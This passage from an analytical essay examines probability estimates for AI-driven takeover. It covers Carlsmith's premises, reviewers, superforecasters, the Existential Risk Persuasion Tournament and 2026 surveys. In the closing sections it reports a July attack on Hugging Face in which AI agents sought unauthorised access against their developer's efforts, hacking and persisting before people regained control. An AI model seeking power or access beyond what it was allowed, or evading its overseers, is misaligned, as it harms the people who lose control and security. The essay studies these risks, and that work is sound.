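| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't | 40% | 58% |
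| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | About 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises cover most of the route from misbehaviour to takeover. Multiplying his probabilities for them gives a 26 per cent chance that, if dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones, some of them will do enormous damage and go on to disempower humanity. This figure covers every system that people deploy over several decades, so it is of very little use for estimating the chance that any one incident will end in takeover.

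The fifth premise starts from a situation far worse than anything in 2026, with a trillion dollars in damage. That is about a hundred times the estimated damage from NotPetya. Carlsmith compares it to roughly six Hurricane Katrinas and sees "a very big difference" between that and the loss of all human power. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so a country can lose much more than a trillion dollars and recover.

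His 40 per cent reflects considerations on both sides. A power-seeking system has to overcome the defences of its own time, which may include other AI systems that do what people want. But by then people may have automated much more of the infrastructure it would want to control. AI systems could also disempower people without any single system taking control, just as humans disempowered chimpanzees without any one human ruling the world.

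### How much the fifth premise matters

If *q* is the probability of the fifth premise and the other five stay at Carlsmith's values, the overall probability is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × *q* × 0.95 ≈ 0.128 × *q*.

His own value of 40 per cent for the fifth premise gives an overall probability of 5.1 per cent. A value of 5 per cent would give about 0.6 per cent, and 90 per cent would give about 12 per cent. Two readers who accept the rest of his argument can therefore reach overall probabilities that differ by a factor of 18.

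Even if disempowerment were certain to follow a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith's overall estimate would be just under 13 per cent, so anyone who puts the overall risk at 50 per cent must disagree with him about an earlier premise. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. If he had changed only the fifth premise, he would have had to raise it to about 78 per cent, but he doesn't say in his note which premises he changed.

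Changing the probability of one premise at a time is also somewhat artificial, because someone who expects governments and companies to respond badly to early failures will usually raise the probability of the fourth premise as well as the fifth. When Carlsmith used low and then high values for all the premises together, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He reports that even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also treats the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

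### What the reviewers thought

Eleven reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave a separate probability for the fifth premise. Their median was 50 per cent, a little higher than his. Although they had all read the same argument, their answers ranged from well under 1 per cent to 95 per cent.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, gave the 95 per cent. He was pessimistic about how civilisation would respond, and thought disempowerment was very likely once failures were that large. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, gave 20 per cent. He thought people could correct failures fairly easily unless AI abilities rose explosively or many systems kept up the same deception for a long time. His reasons included competition between many AI systems, better computer security, control over compute, and help from other AI systems. The philosopher Ben Levinstein gave 50 per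 cent. He wanted more attention paid to advantages people might have besides intelligence, and to the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily. Thorstad, who doubted that disempowerment would be permanent, gave 0.5 per cent.

Soares didn't estimate the fifth premise separately, but he made an argument that would make it nearly certain. He thinks there is only a narrow range of capability between a system too weak to do enormous damage and one too strong for people to correct. If so, the fifth premise will usually hold if the fourth does. This is persuasive if one system causes the whole trillion dollars of damage while people are trying to stop it, but Carlsmith's threshold is for the total damage from all systems. A thousand incidents costing a billion dollars each would also meet it, even if people contained every one.

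Some reviewers gave this step a high probability but the whole argument a low one, so their low overall figures are not evidence that escaped systems are easy to contain. David Wallace, another philosopher, gave 75 per cent for the fifth premise but only 2 per cent for the whole argument, mainly because he thought such systems were unlikely to exist by 2070. An anonymous reviewer also gave 2 per cent overall, with 10 per cent for the fourth premise and 90 per cent for the fifth. That reviewer expected people to correct early failures in time, but not to recover if they didn't.

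### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Carlsmith discusses the superforecasters' assessment in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasting company Good Judgment organised the assessment, and Carlsmith's employer paid for it. Multiplying the superforecasters' first four probabilities gives about a 10 per cent chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Carlsmith's probabilities give about 14 per cent, which is close. They differ much more on the next step, which he puts at 40 per cent and the superforecasters put at 5 per cent.

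They also disagree about the sixth premise, which concerns how bad permanent disempowerment would be. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics and is less inclined to defer to forecasters about it. A person could think disempowerment very likely and still give a low overall probability, because a future controlled by AI systems might be good.

The superforecasters' six numbers multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but they gave 1 per cent when asked directly about the whole argument. Part of the gap may come from using medians, since the median answer to each question can come from a different person. People may also find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones probabilities that are too low. Kokotajlo's numbers also multiply to less than his overall estimate, 44 per cent compared with 65 per cent. If this bias exists, it probably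 affects the fifth premise more than the first, because a forecaster has to assume the first four are true before answering.

Carlsmith read the superforecasters' written arguments and wasn't much persuaded by them, but he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He is unsure how far to defer to people whose record is mostly on short-range questions. That doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to his own forecast for 2070, because nobody has a good record of predicting events of this kind.

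### From catastrophe to extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is an older and rougher way to isolate the later steps. As described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought experts and superforecasters together from June to October 2022 and paid them for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy, but few of them changed their minds.

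The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the organisers, gives the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. The last column shows the extinction median divided by the catastrophe median.

| Group and date | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
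|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

For 2100, the experts' median for catastrophe is 5.6 times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction is about eight times as high. The ratios of extinction to catastrophe in the last column are much closer, at 25 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters. So the groups seem to disagree mostly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and less about whether the catastrophe would kill everyone. But the ratios for 2050 are far apart, so their closeness for 2100 may be partly a coincidence.

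It's tempting to read the experts' 25 per cent as the probability of extinction if AI causes a catastrophe. For one person, dividing the two forecasts does give roughly that, because extinction would almost always involve a catastrophe on the way. For a group's medians, it may not. Suppose three forecasters give these answers:

- The first gives 2 per cent for catastrophe and 1 per cent for extinction, a ratio of 50 per cent.
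- The second gives 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent, a ratio of 1 per cent.
- The third gives 20 per cent and 4 per cent, a ratio of 20 per cent.

The median for catastrophe is 10 per cent, from the second forecaster, and the median for extinction is 1 per cent, from the first. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives 10 per cent, which none of the three forecasters believes. To find the group's typical view, the organisers would have to calculate each person's ratio and take the median, which here is 20 per cent.

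The ratio also measures a different step from Carlsmith's fifth premise, because an AI-assisted war could kill a tenth of humanity without any system seeking power, and a takeover could leave everyone alive.

Hadshar reports that sceptics in the tournament teams raised much the same physical obstacles to extinction as RAND's study did. Others replied that there were many possible methods and that an attempt might need to succeed only once.

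Part of the gap in the totals came from doubts about whether very advanced AI would arrive. Hadshar reports that participants in a follow-up survey had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. AGI here means AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Under that assumption, the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent and the experts put it at 6 per cent. For 2200 the figures were 3 and 7 per cent, a much smaller gap than in the main forecasts.

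There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement notes that in a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction by a factor of about a million. The effect was probably weaker among people used to probabilities, but a forecast of 0.38 per cent looks more precise than it is. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, says their group hardly argued at all.

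The tournament's short-range questions give some evidence about which group knew more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. This is a good reason to distrust low probabilities for Carlsmith's first premise, but a weak reason to distrust them for the fifth, because a mathematics test measures what a system can do, not whether people can stop it. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the institute found no correlation between accuracy and views on existential risk.

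### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in a survey that ended in May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the next survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June and asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and those errors would not require an AI system to seize any access.

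The same experts thought a far larger disaster much less likely. Their median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2 and 10 per cent. Even with rapid progress, the 2050 forecast is about a twelfth of the forecast for a smaller event. That comparison has the same weakness as the tournament ratios, and only one of the two forecasts assumes rapid progress.

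For another question, the Forecasting Research Institute did calculate a ratio for each respondent, dividing each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about 67 per cent of the total risk this century to AI. Dividing the median probabilities, 10 and 15 per cent, happens to give the same result here. Using individual ratios for the fourth and fifth premises would give a much better estimate of this step than dividing published medians.

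### The verdict on present systems

The *International AI Safety Report* gives no percentage and addresses a narrower question, whether today's AI could cause a loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the report's first edition as finding "broad consensus" that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. The first edition also described experts as sharply divided about the next several years, with some calling loss of control implausible and others likely. The second edition, published in February 2026, again judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities.

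That verdict came five months before the attack on Hugging Face. The July agents showed some of the abilities it had described as missing, since they combined hacking, coordination and persistence outside a laboratory exercise. But none is known to have outlasted its developer's efforts to stop it, so the central judgement that present systems can't put themselves beyond human control is still consistent with the public record. That judgement needs to be reassessed for models released since.

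All the forecasts above also predate the July attack. The attack is a reason to raise the probability of the fourth premise, because agents sought access that nobody had given them, despite their developer's attempts to prevent this. It bears much less on the fifth premise, because the damage was a tiny fraction of a trillion dollars and people regained control within days or weeks.
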